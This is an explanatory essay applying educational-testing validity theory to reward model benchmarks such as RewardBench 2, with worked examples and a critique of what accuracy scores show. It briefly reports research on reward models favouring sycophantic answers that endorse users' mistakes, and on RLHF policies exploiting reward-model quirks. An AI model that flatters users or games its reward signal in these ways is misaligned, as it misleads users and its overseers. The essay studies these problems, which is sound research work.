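# Validity Arguments for Reward Model Benchmarks

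## Reward models and how benchmarks score them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that judges a language model's answers. It either gives a response to a prompt a numerical score or picks the best of several responses. AI developers use these results to choose among candidate answers and to train language models to write answers that score higher. People cannot read everything a language model writes, so developers use the reward model in place of human judgment, and its mistakes affect both the answers it selects and the models trained with it.

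Researchers evaluate a reward model with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses labelled to show which is better. They usually report accuracy, the share of items on which the reward model ranks the labelled-best response first. High accuracy often serves as evidence that a reward model evaluates responses as people intend. Whether it is good evidence is a question of validity, a term from educational testing for how well a test score supports the conclusions people draw from it.

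### From one item to a score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. One is a geometry question about how to classify triangle ABC, whose angles measure 27°, 73° and 80°. Of the four responses that come with it, one works through the angles and correctly concludes that the triangle is acute and scalene. The other three conclude that it is obtuse, two of them based on the false claim that 80° is more than 90°.

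A typical reward model takes the prompt and one response at a time and gives each of the four responses a score. Suppose it gives the correct response 2.0 and the wrong ones 0.5, −0.3 and −1.1. The benchmark records only whether the correct response scored highest, so this item counts as one point. If any of the wrong responses had scored 2.1, the item would have counted as zero.

The benchmark has 183 mathematics items of this form. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, ranks the correct response first on 142 of them (77.6%). The average of its scores in mathematics and five other domains is 84.1, the highest overall score in Malik and colleagues' published table.

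### How developers train a reward model

Developers train a reward model on a large set of preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one, with the choice made by a human annotator, another language model or an automatic check. Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the model until chosen responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones.

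The standard way to turn two numbers into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of response *y* to prompt *x*, the predicted probability that response *y*₁ is the better of two is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The two responses in the triangle item score 2.0 and 0.5, so the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about an 82% chance that the first response is better. Training minimizes the loss log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score)), averaged over all pairs. The loss for this pair is 0.20 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.70 if the annotator chose the second, so the model's parameters change most on pairs that it ranks confidently and wrongly.

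Only the difference between the scores matters here, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same 82%. A reward of 2.0 therefore means nothing by itself, and the raw scores of two different reward models are not comparable. This is one reason benchmarks count rankings instead.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model with only the Bradley-Terry objective, on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million. Human annotators checked a small core of the data, using search engines for factual claims and running code to test programming answers. Language models then labelled further pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. In the last and by far the largest stage, language models and earlier reward models did all the labelling and filtering.

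*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, calls models that output only a number scalar reward models. A generative reward model writes out reasons in ordinary language before it gives its verdict. On the triangle item, it might compare each angle with 90°, write that none exceeds it, and then name the best response. Some generative reward models rate one response at a time, and others compare several. Many are general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges. Scalar models take less compute to run because they need a single pass and write nothing. Generative models produce text that a person can inspect, though the text may not reflect what produced the verdict.

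### What developers do with the scores

In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The language model does not change. A RewardBench 2 item is in effect a best-of-4 selection in which the right choice is known beforehand. Real applications often draw more candidates. Malik and colleagues, for example, generated 16 per prompt in their own best-of-N experiments.

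Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes the language model, called the policy in this setting. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to maximize the expected reward over all prompts, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. As training continues, the reward model has to score responses that the policy would not have generated at the start but now generates because similar ones scored well.

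### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

The first benchmark built for reward models was *RewardBench*, released in 2024 by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. Each item pairs a prompt with one chosen and one rejected response, and the reward model gets the item right if it scores the chosen response higher. The share of items it gets right is called pairwise accuracy, and random guessing yields 50%. The items fall into four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. By design, many of the rejected responses have a small but checkable fault, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact.

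The benchmark soon became too easy for reward models. By 2025, several scored above 93%, and Liu and colleagues found that gains from roughly 80% into the nineties did not consistently come with gains on other benchmarks.

Malik, Pyatkin and their co-authors, most of them at Ai2, designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than the original RewardBench. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it, and one large reward model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, drops from 95.1 to 76.5. Part of the drop comes from the format. Each ordinary item has one correct response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The prompts are also newer, with about 70% drawn from previously unreleased questions that people had typed to chatbots, and the designers checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. The responses come from 20 language models, plus some that people wrote.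 The paper appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), listed as *RewardEval* on the conference website and as *RewardBench 2* in the proceedings.

The six domains differ in size and in what makes a response correct. The last two columns give results for the Skywork model and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model from 2025 used here as a generative judge.

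| Domain | Items | What sets the correct response apart | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors; the others contain some, often subtle | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an exact constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that the others comply with | 96.7 | 88.1 |
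| Focus | 495 | Answers the question; the others answer a slightly different one | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Several responses are correct | 81.2 | 81.1 |

The labelling method also varies by domain. For instruction-following, a small program checks the constraint. Two language models must agree on each factuality label, and the designers checked every math and safety item by hand. Even with these checks, "correct" means "labelled correct", and *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found that some labels are wrong.

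Ties items have several correct answers, so they need their own scoring rule. The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven correct answers, and a reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer without strongly favouring one of the seven. The Ties score combines two tests: whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose "red" gets 3.0, "green" 2.6 and "violet" 2.4, while the wrong answer "beige" gets 2.2. These scores pass the first test but fail the second, because the gap of 0.2 between "violet" and "beige" is smaller than the spread of 0.6 between "red" and "violet". A policy trained on such scores would gain more from switching from "violet" to "red" than from switching from "beige" to "violet".

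The final score is the average of the six domain scores, regardless of how many items each domain has, so one instruction-following item moves the total about three times as much as one Focus item. If domains were weighted by their number of items, the Skywork model would score about 88.7 instead of 84.1, because its best results are in two of the biggest domains. The average also hides large differences within domains. Gemini 2.5 Pro trails the Skywork model by less than five points overall, but it leads by twelve in math and trails by eighteen in Focus.

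Three other benchmarks often appear beside these two:

- RM-Bench tests whether a reward model notices small errors in content when the style and length of the responses vary, so that polish cannot pass for correctness.
- RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios with 25,845 test instances, by the count in *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), and includes both pairwise and best-of-N items.
- PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) combines votes by users of a public chatbot-comparison site with right and wrong answers to five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following.

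### Scores in late 2026

Leading results on RewardBench 2 under its usual scoring are in the mid-eighties. In *Skill-RM*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave a general-purpose model, Qwen3.5-27B, a written evaluation procedure with checklists and tools to use as needed. It scored 85.0, compared with 81.1 for the same model with an ordinary judging prompt, and 86.0 when it also had reference material specific to each item. The much smaller Skywork model scored only slightly lower, at 84.1. *PoEM* (2026), a September paper on predicting reinforcement learning outcomes, still used it as a strong reference. Precise instruction following remains difficult. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a judge with tools scored 55.0 on this category, well above the 41.9 of the next-best method compared but below the Skywork model's 66.3.

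However, published scores on this benchmark are not always comparable, because generative judges can be scored in several ways. Malik and colleagues tried two methods and reported each model's better result. In one, the judge picked from all four responses. In the other, it rated each response from 1 to 10, with partial credit for a shared top rating. *VERA* (2026) has its judges pick among four responses in four rotated orders and averages the scores, which evens out any preference for a position. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each item into three pairwise comparisons and gives credit only if all three are correct. This doesn't change a scalar model's score, because the top-scoring response wins all its comparisons anyway, but a judge guessing at random on each comparison would pass one item in eight instead of one in four. Coverage also varies, since *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties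 domain.

*R-Align* (2026) lists a RewardBench 2 score of 88.5 for RRM-32B, a generative reward model. Chen and colleagues ran the same model and got 70.1. This 18-point gap most likely comes from differences in procedure, and it is larger than the gap between most models that anyone would want to compare. The Skywork model scores 84.1, so RRM-32B ranks above it on the first figure and well below it on the second.

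### What the accuracy figure leaves out

Outside the Ties domain, accuracy does not depend on the size of the margin. Scores of 2.0 and 0.5 count the same as scores of 0.51 and 0.50, although under the Bradley-Terry formula the first pair implies an 82% chance that the higher-scored response is preferred and the second implies just over 50%. Best-of-N selection does not depend on the size of the margin either, but in RLHF larger differences in reward have a stronger effect on the policy.

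It is useful to know how close a judgment between responses was. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that produces a spread of possible scores for each response. When they set aside the 30% of RMB's helpfulness pairs on which the model was least certain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. People often disagree too. In a dataset where several annotators had rated the same responses for helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, Wang and colleagues found that the ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the responses. A benchmark item with a single correct response cannot represent that kind of disagreement.

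Benchmark scores also don't record why a reward model preferred an answer. A model can rank the acute-scalene answer first because its scores respond to the geometry or because they respond to the neatly numbered steps that answer happens to use, and it earns the point either way. Even when a generative reward model writes out its reasons, the benchmark counts only the verdict, so a correct choice earns the same credit whether the argument before it is sound or muddled.

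Developers also use reward models under different conditions from those in the benchmark. RewardBench 2 uses fixed responses from a wide mix of models that were available when its designers assembled it. A developer will apply a reward model to the output of one particular policy, perhaps with many more than four candidates per prompt. In RLHF, that output also changes in response to the scores. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores tracked best-of-N results closely but RLHF results much more loosely. They advise developers to interpret the score in light of their own training setup instead of just adopting the top-ranked model.

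## How argument-based validation works

Malik and colleagues' advice to interpret a benchmark score in light of one's own training setup matches a principle that educational testing adopted decades ago. Validity is a property of the conclusions people draw from test scores and the actions they base on them, not of the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the test developer Educational Testing Service, gave an influential statement of this view in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995). He described validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support "interpretations and actions on the basis of test scores".

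Suppose a school uses a mathematics test to decide who takes calculus, and the state uses the same scores to decide which teachers get a bonus. Evidence that high scorers do well in calculus supports the school's use of the scores but has almost no bearing on the state's use, which depends on whether good teaching raised the scores.

Testers had traditionally recognized three separate kinds of validity: whether a test had the right content, whether its scores predicted some outcome, and whether the scores reflected an underlying trait. Testers could offer one kind in place of another. Messick treated all three as evidence on a single question, what the scores mean.

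A test's construct is the attribute its designers want to measure. Messick identified two main threats to measuring it. Construct underrepresentation occurs when a test leaves out part of the construct, such as when an algebra test has no word problems. Construct-irrelevant variance occurs when something other than the construct affects the scores. For example, wordy questions on a science test make weak readers' scores too low, and a reading comprehension passage makes scores too high for students who have already read it. Messick thought both threats were present in every assessment.

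Whether a skill or preference is irrelevant depends on the construct. In Messick's example, skill at explaining mathematical ideas might contaminate a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of the broader "mathematical power" that was a goal of American teaching standards. Similarly, a reward model's preference for clearly laid-out answers is a fault if the benchmark should measure only factual judgment, but not if the intended standard also includes clarity.

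### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is the testing profession's main guidance in the United States, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME). It defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation of test scores for a given use. Shepard (2016) calls this a consensus definition.

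The latest published edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the scholars who would revise it, and the revision was still under way in spring 2026. The programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists an April 10 session about the revision, and AERA and NCME invited comments on proposed changes at a related session.

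The 2014 edition describes five sources of validity evidence. Evidence from test content concerns how well the items represent the construct. For a licensing exam, specialists might list the main parts of the job, assign each question to one of them and look for gaps.

Evidence from response processes concerns how test takers arrive at their answers. A test of mathematical reasoning is suspect if students can pass it with a memorized procedure, so researchers ask students to explain their strategies, or record their eye movements and response times. They can also study judges, for example by checking whether neat handwriting sways people who are supposed to mark only an essay's content. A reward model is both a test taker and a judge, because a benchmark tests it by having it judge responses.

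Evidence from internal structure is about whether a test's items relate to one another as the theory of the construct predicts. If a health survey is meant to measure physical and emotional discomfort, answers about pain should correlate more strongly with other answers about the body than with answers about mood. Researchers also look for items on which two groups of equal overall ability perform differently.

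Evidence from relations to other variables comes from outside the test. Scores on a multiple-choice reading test should correlate closely with scores on essays about the same kind of text, and less closely with scores on a logic test. If the test is supposed to predict something, such as success in a job, researchers compare scores with that outcome, and the quality of this evidence depends on how well they measure success.

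The last source is the consequences of testing. When a school district tests only some subjects, for instance, teachers may neglect the others. Theorists disagree about whether consequences are part of validity. In the 2014 edition, a harmful consequence counts against an interpretation only if it results from a flaw in the measurement, such as an omitted skill or an irrelevant influence.

Each claim in an interpretation needs support, though the interpretation does not always need all five sources of evidence. Strong evidence for one claim does not make up for missing evidence for another.

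### Kane's two steps

A list of sources of evidence doesn't show which study to do first. The measurement theorist Michael Kane proposed starting with the conclusion people want to draw and working out what they must assume to reach it. They first write down the inferences and assumptions that lead from observed responses to a claim or decision, which Kane called the interpretation/use argument. They then evaluate that argument against the evidence for and against each assumption, and this evaluation is the validity argument. Shepard credits Kane's approach with helping researchers set priorities.

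One of Kane's early examples, which Messick discusses, is a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Suppose the test has 40 questions, the cutoff for calculus is 28, and a student gets 32 right. The college has to make four inferences to go from the student's answers to a decision to place the student in calculus. Each inference needs a warrant, a general rule that justifies moving from one claim to the next.

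The scoring inference goes from the student's answers to the score of 32. Its warrant is that the marking rule is appropriate and the markers applied it correctly, which assumes, among other things, that the answer key is right. An error in the key would defeat the inference, as would two markers giving the same paper different scores. The inference also depends on how points are combined. Messick noted that Kane's analysis had not examined the use of a simple total, which lets a student who is excellent at some algebra skills make up for being poor at others that calculus also requires.

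The generalization inference goes from the score on these 40 questions to expected performance on all questions of the same kind. Its warrant is that the questions are a large enough and representative sample. If they are a random sample, the standard error of the student's 80% score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 6.3 percentage points. The student's success rate on all such questions could then plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 92%, which extends below the 70% cutoff. A much lower score on a second version of the test, or evidence that the student had seen the questions beforehand, would count against the inference. Adding questions narrows the range only if they come from the whole domain, because another 40 from the same textbook chapter would mostly provide information the college already has.

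The extrapolation inference goes from performance on test questions to performance in the setting that matters, here the calculus course. Its warrant is that the test draws on the skills the course requires. The college can compare test questions with the algebra in calculus assignments and check whether high scorers later get better grades. The inference fails if they don't, or if wordy questions lowered capable students' scores. However, a weak correlation with grades is ambiguous because grades may reflect attendance more than mathematical skill.

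The decision inference goes from an interpreted score to an action. Its warrant is that acting on the scores this way leads to better results than the alternatives. Suppose 85% of students above the cutoff pass calculus, while 40% of those below it pass whether they enroll directly or take remedial algebra first. The test predicts success in calculus well, but the remedial course delays low scorers by a term without improving their chances of passing. The placement rule would be bad even if the first three inferences were sound.

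Most of the five sources of evidence bear on more than one inference. The table shows what each could contribute in the placement example.

| Source of evidence | Scoring | Generalization | Extrapolation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Experts check the answer key | Experts check that questions cover the whole algebra domain | Comparison of test questions with calculus assignments | Whether the remedial course teaches the skills tested |
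| Response processes | Whether markers follow the marking rule | Signs that students recall leaked questions | Whether students solve questions with skills that calculus needs | Little direct bearing |
| Internal structure | Whether the skills belong in one total | Consistency between halves of the test | Whether questions work alike for different groups | Whether separate skill scores would place students better |
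| Relations to other variables | Agreement with an independent marker | Scores on a second version | Later calculus grades | Pass rates of similar students after each placement |
| Consequences | Harm caused by marking errors | Little direct bearing | Harm caused by a skill the test omits | Benefits and costs to the students placed |

Kane's approach has spread beyond education. Hawkins, Sawatzky and colleagues (2026) apply it to health questionnaires in *The argument-based approach to validity*. Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* (2022) credits Kane with a practical way to organize studies but warns that a full diagram of claims, warrants and exceptions can overwhelm the people carrying out the studies. It also says there is too little guidance on how to combine separately supported inferences into one judgment. The article reports Kane's view that evaluators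 may mostly look for evidence supporting the intended interpretation early on, but have to try to refute that interpretation once a testing program is established.

### When a machine scores the essays

Testing organizations had to validate automated scoring long before reward models existed. A traditional essay-scoring program computes features of an essay, such as its rate of grammatical errors and range of vocabulary, and weights them so that their total matches human markers' scores as closely as possible. Like a reward model, it is trained on human judgments and then used in place of them, and agreement with people is the most common evidence of its quality. *Evaluating Computer Automated Scoring* describes that agreement as generally high.

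In 2002, Brian Clauser, Michael Kane and David Swanson argued that the criteria for a sound interpretation are the same whether a person or a computer does the scoring, but that different parts of the argument need emphasis. A program applies the same rule to every essay, which removes the inconsistency of tired or lenient markers and so supports the generalization inference. But consistency doesn't help if the rule is wrong. For example, if long essays in the training data tended to be good, the program may reward length in every essay it scores.

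Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, set out acceptance criteria for high-stakes tests. They drew on practice at Educational Testing Service, and other testing programs have used their thresholds widely:

- Agreement between machine and human scores, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between machine and human should be no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two humans. If two people reach 0.85 on an essay question, the machine needs 0.75.
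- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score. For subgroups of test takers, such as speakers of a particular first language, the limit is 0.10.

Quadratic weighted kappa compares the disagreements between two sets of scores with those that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score *i* from the human and *j* from the machine, and *E*ᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance if each kept its own distribution of scores. Squaring the difference between the two scores makes a two-point error count four times as much as a one-point error.

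Suppose a human and a machine each score 100 essays from 1 to 3, and each gives 20 ones, 60 twos and 20 threes. They agree on 76 essays and differ by one point on the other 24. The observed disagreement is 24, chance would produce 80, and kappa is 1 − 24/80 = 0.70, just enough to pass. If 8 of the 24 disagreements were by two points and the score distributions stayed the same, the observed disagreement would be 16 + 8 × 4 = 48 and kappa would be 0.40. The rate of exact agreement is 76% in both cases because, like benchmark accuracy, it does not depend on the size of mistakes.

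The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, on machine scoring of the state's school tests, still uses exact agreement, weighted kappa and standardized differences.

The thresholds mainly concern the scoring inference. Williamson and colleagues did not treat agreement with human scores as enough, and made it one of five areas of evidence in their framework. The others are the fit between what the program can score and what the test is for, relations with independent measures of the same ability, consistency across tasks and versions of the test, and effects on test takers and subgroups. Independent measures matter because a program trained on human scores can also learn the markers' mistakes. If markers overrate long essays, a program that does the same will agree with them more closely and get a higher kappa.

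High agreement on past essays is also weak evidence of how the program will perform once students learn how it works and write for it. If the program rewards length, students can raise their scores by padding their essays, an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. The policy in RLHF is in a similar position because it is trained to raise its score from the reward model.

Outsiders often cannot check which features a scoring program uses. NCME's *Testing Standards* identifies a tension between keeping companies' scoring algorithms proprietary and meeting test users' need to evaluate them. Anyone can download and probe an open reward model like Skywork's, but outsiders may see only the outputs of a commercial model used as a judge.

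### Rival accounts of validity

Some theorists think Kane's approach misses what makes something a measurement. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2004 that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer meets this definition because heat makes the mercury expand. A correlation between the scores and the attribute is not enough. If height and vocabulary rise together in a group of children, a tape measure will predict their vocabulary, but it doesn't measure vocabulary because differences in vocabulary don't cause the differences in height.

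The causal account and Kane's can lead to different conclusions about a reward model benchmark. Suppose that the correct answers in a benchmark happen to be tidily formatted, and that some reward models respond more strongly to tidy formatting than others. Those models will then get higher accuracy. On the causal account, this benchmark does not measure aligned judgment, meaning the ability to rank responses according to the intended standard and for reasons that count under it. On Kane's account, validity depends on the claim made from the scores. A developer could still be justified in expecting a high-scoring model to be accurate on similar items, but not in concluding that it has aligned judgment.

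Borsboom objects that Kane's method accepts almost any kind of claim and evidence, whether or not a test measures anything. That breadth is an advantage for a developer choosing a reward model, because the choice depends on cost, the planned use and the available alternatives as well as measurement. Kane's method can also include causal evidence. A claim about aligned judgment rests on an assumption about how a reward model reaches its verdicts, and experiments on the model can test that assumption. Messick thought that direct study of the processes behind test responses might be the most illuminating evidence of all.

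Freiesleben (2026), a philosopher at LMU Munich, makes a different criticism in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*. Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires too much of language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess an attribute such as reasoning instead of just behaving as if it did. Research on models' internal workings has mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers. Kane's approach avoids this problem, but Freiesleben argues that it offers little help in defining the construct, so someone could examine every inference from a "reasoning" score without settling what reasoning means.

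Freiesleben's solution is the nomological network, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced in 1955. It defines a construct by its relations to other constructs and to observable things, and researchers test whether those relations hold. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which treats reasoning as a broad ability that covers narrower tasks, such as working out that 21 comes next in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Reasoning should also correlate with other broad abilities, such as working memory. If models that do well on number sequences are no better than others at logic puzzles or planning, either the sequences are a poor test of reasoning or the network is wrong.

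A theory of human abilities may not describe language models. Freiesleben accepts this and expects that a network for models may end up different, but still recommends starting with the human one, because people who read that a model can reason will take "reason" in its ordinary sense. Such networks should be easier to build for models than for people, since researchers can run one model on hundreds of tests, while few human volunteers would sit through that many.

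The two approaches are compatible. Freiesleben cites Kane's own view that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network to support them. Aligned judgment is such a construct, so an argument about it has to specify what else a model with aligned judgment should do, such as keep its ranking when a response gets longer without getting better. Otherwise, calling a model aligned may mean little more than that it scores well on the benchmark.

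### Validity arguments for AI benchmarks

AI researchers have only recently begun to apply these ideas to benchmarks. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean, Ryan Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Just over half of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Many papers therefore leave out evidence that a validity argument needs. Their benchmarks may still support true conclusions, since a test can measure the right thing even if its designers never checked.

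Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapted Kane's method to machine learning. They represent an interpretation as *M*(*F*) ∧ *A* → *I*: the benchmark measurements *M* of a set of models *F*, together with extra assumptions *A*, imply the inference *I*. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Define the intended inference, including the construct and the scope of the claim.
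2. Specify conditions that would make each part of the inference valid.
3. Gather evidence for and against those conditions.
4. Limit the inference to what the evidence supports, then validate the narrower version.

Kane compares a validity argument to a bridge, where one failed span can make crossing impossible however strong the others are. Work that borrows this comparison therefore advises researchers to focus on the weakest part of the argument.

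One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies is ImageNet, a benchmark in which models assign photographs to 1,000 categories. The best reported error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in image classification generally. Freiesleben and Zezulka break that conclusion into three inferences: from the test images to similar images, from ImageNet to other image benchmarks, and from benchmarks to the task of image classification.

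ImageNet results generalized fairly well to similar images. When other researchers rebuilt the test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Scores also often fell sharply on other image benchmarks, while rankings remained stable. Using ImageNet scores to measure image classification in general raised conceptual problems. An estimated 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels, but only one counts as correct. The usual scoring rule also gives a model full credit if any of its five guesses is right, even if it guesses "tiger" and "shovel" as well as "miniature schnauzer" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which models are better more than claims about how often a model will be right.

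Conclusions drawn from low scores need an argument as well. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 submitted models predicted outcomes in teenagers' lives, such as school grades, from years of interviews with their families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, concluding from such scores that people's lives are inherently unpredictable also requires evidence that the dataset was large enough, that the models were varied enough and that the interviews covered the relevant facts.

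Their scheme begins with generalization and has no separate scoring inference. They discuss ImageNet's labels mainly when they ask whether the benchmark captures the task. That works reasonably well for photographs, because people usually agree on whether a picture shows a schnauzer. In a reward model benchmark, a label often records a person's or model's judgment about which answer is better, and that judgment may be wrong. Kane's argument starts with a scoring inference, which addresses this possibility before the question of whether the score will hold elsewhere.

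## What a high score is taken to mean

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, and people could take that score to support at least six claims. The table applies Kane's first step to these claims. It lists them from the one that assumes least to the one that assumes most, with the assumption each one adds.

| Claim about the Skywork model | What one must also assume |
|---|---|
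| It picked the labelled answer on most of these items | The evaluators ran the model and counted its results correctly |
| It would do about as well on similar items | The items are a fair sample of their kind, and the model did not meet them in training |
| It prefers better responses | The labels mark the better response, and the six domains cover most of what makes a response better |
| It is a good selector in best-of-N | It stays accurate when one language model writes all the candidates and there are many of them |
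| It is a good training signal | It stays accurate as the policy changes, and the gaps between its scores are informative |
| Its judgment is aligned | It ranks responses for the right reasons, and would do so on unfamiliar cases |

The weakest claim is in little doubt, since Liu and colleagues, who built the model, and Malik and colleagues, who built the benchmark, both report a score of 84.1. Kane would check the labels at this point, as part of the scoring inference. In the table, this check first appears with the claim about better responses, because the Skywork model can reproduce the benchmark's labels whether or not the labels are right.

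A reward model that prefers better responses on a benchmark isn't necessarily a good selector, because its error rate depends on the number of candidates. Suppose a reward model overrates one in every hundred wrong responses so badly that it ranks them above any correct one. A RewardBench 2 item has three wrong responses, so about 3% of items would contain one of these. If a developer draws 32 candidates and half are wrong, about 15% of the sets would. In this example, the same fault would cause errors about five times as often in use as on the benchmark.

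Malik and colleagues cite research by Noam Razin and colleagues showing that the outcome of RLHF depends on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses, as well as on their order. A reward model could rank every response correctly, and for the right reasons, but still be a weak training signal because its scores are nearly equal. So although the table ranks the claims by how much they assume, a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones.

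### Aligned with what?

Aligned judgment requires ranking answers correctly for the right reasons, on both familiar and unfamiliar cases, but accuracy is direct evidence only about the ranking. A reward model could also score 84.1 if it had only learned what correct answers from the benchmark's 20 language models usually look like, but it would fail when a new language model wrote wrong answers in the same style.

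What counts as right depends on the intended standard, which could be annotators' preferences, correctness according to some check, or a written set of values. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) uses written values, turning the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into behavioural criteria with adjustable weights. One way it grades a response is to remove the user's stated opinion from the prompt, generate fresh answers and check whether their substance changes.

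These standards often agree, but the best response can be different under each. In one RewardBench 2 item, someone asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The response labelled best declines and warns of infection and scarring. The other three give instructions, and one calls the project exciting and fun. Suppose this cheerful guide contains a wiring mistake and a drier one is accurate. The refusal is best under a written policy against helping with dangerous projects, while the drier guide is best if the test is whether the instructions work. People voting on the responses might well choose the cheerful guide.

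Several findings make that vote plausible. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) cites an analysis of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous models. Responses that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of comparisons, compared with 36% for other responses, though the analysis did not adjust for other differences between the conversations. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) were most satisfied with genuine answers, but they preferred made-up answers to refusals. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than expert annotators did, and the gap was larger when the response sounded assertive. Annotators also disagree about whether a model should comply or refuse. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that language models acting as judges picked a winner about as often when annotators were divided as when they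 agreed.

Flattery can also lead people to prefer incorrect responses. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) tested the reward model for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. The reward model scored a response that endorsed the user's mistake above a baseline truthful response 95% of the time. A more helpful truthful response usually scored higher than the sycophantic one, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the helpful truthful response less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

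More recent evidence suggests that this pressure toward flattery is limited to certain kinds of questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the gap was often widest where agreeing with the user was appropriate. A reward model that matches annotators will therefore not reward flattery in every case. It is more likely to err on questions where annotators can't easily tell that an answer is false.

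### The standards behind RewardBench 2 and PPE

The labels in RewardBench 2 mostly record correctness. Malik and colleagues did not use human or model preferences as labels because preferences are subjective, and a benchmark built on them would encourage developers to train for those tastes. They also tried to avoid weighing one merit against another. On instruction-following items, they found it unclear whether a poor response that obeys the constraint is better than a good response that breaks it, so they took all four responses to a prompt from the same language model to keep general quality similar.

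The safety domain uses a written policy adapted from the categories and grading rules of CoCoNot, a 2024 dataset on when models should decline requests. It leaves out several categories that are still debated, such as subjective questions. The Skywork model's 96.7 in this domain measures agreement with that policy. A company that wanted its chatbot to explain how to build a tattoo gun safely would need a reward model that the benchmark marks wrong on the tattoo-gun item.

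PPE uses a different standard in each half. Frick, Li and colleagues (*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, 2024) built the preference half from 16,038 comparisons judged by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users. A reward model is right when it picks the response the user picked. The researchers wanted preferences from ordinary use and enough voters that no one person's taste would dominate. They also removed conversations flagged as potentially harmful, so this half probably has few cases like the tattoo gun.

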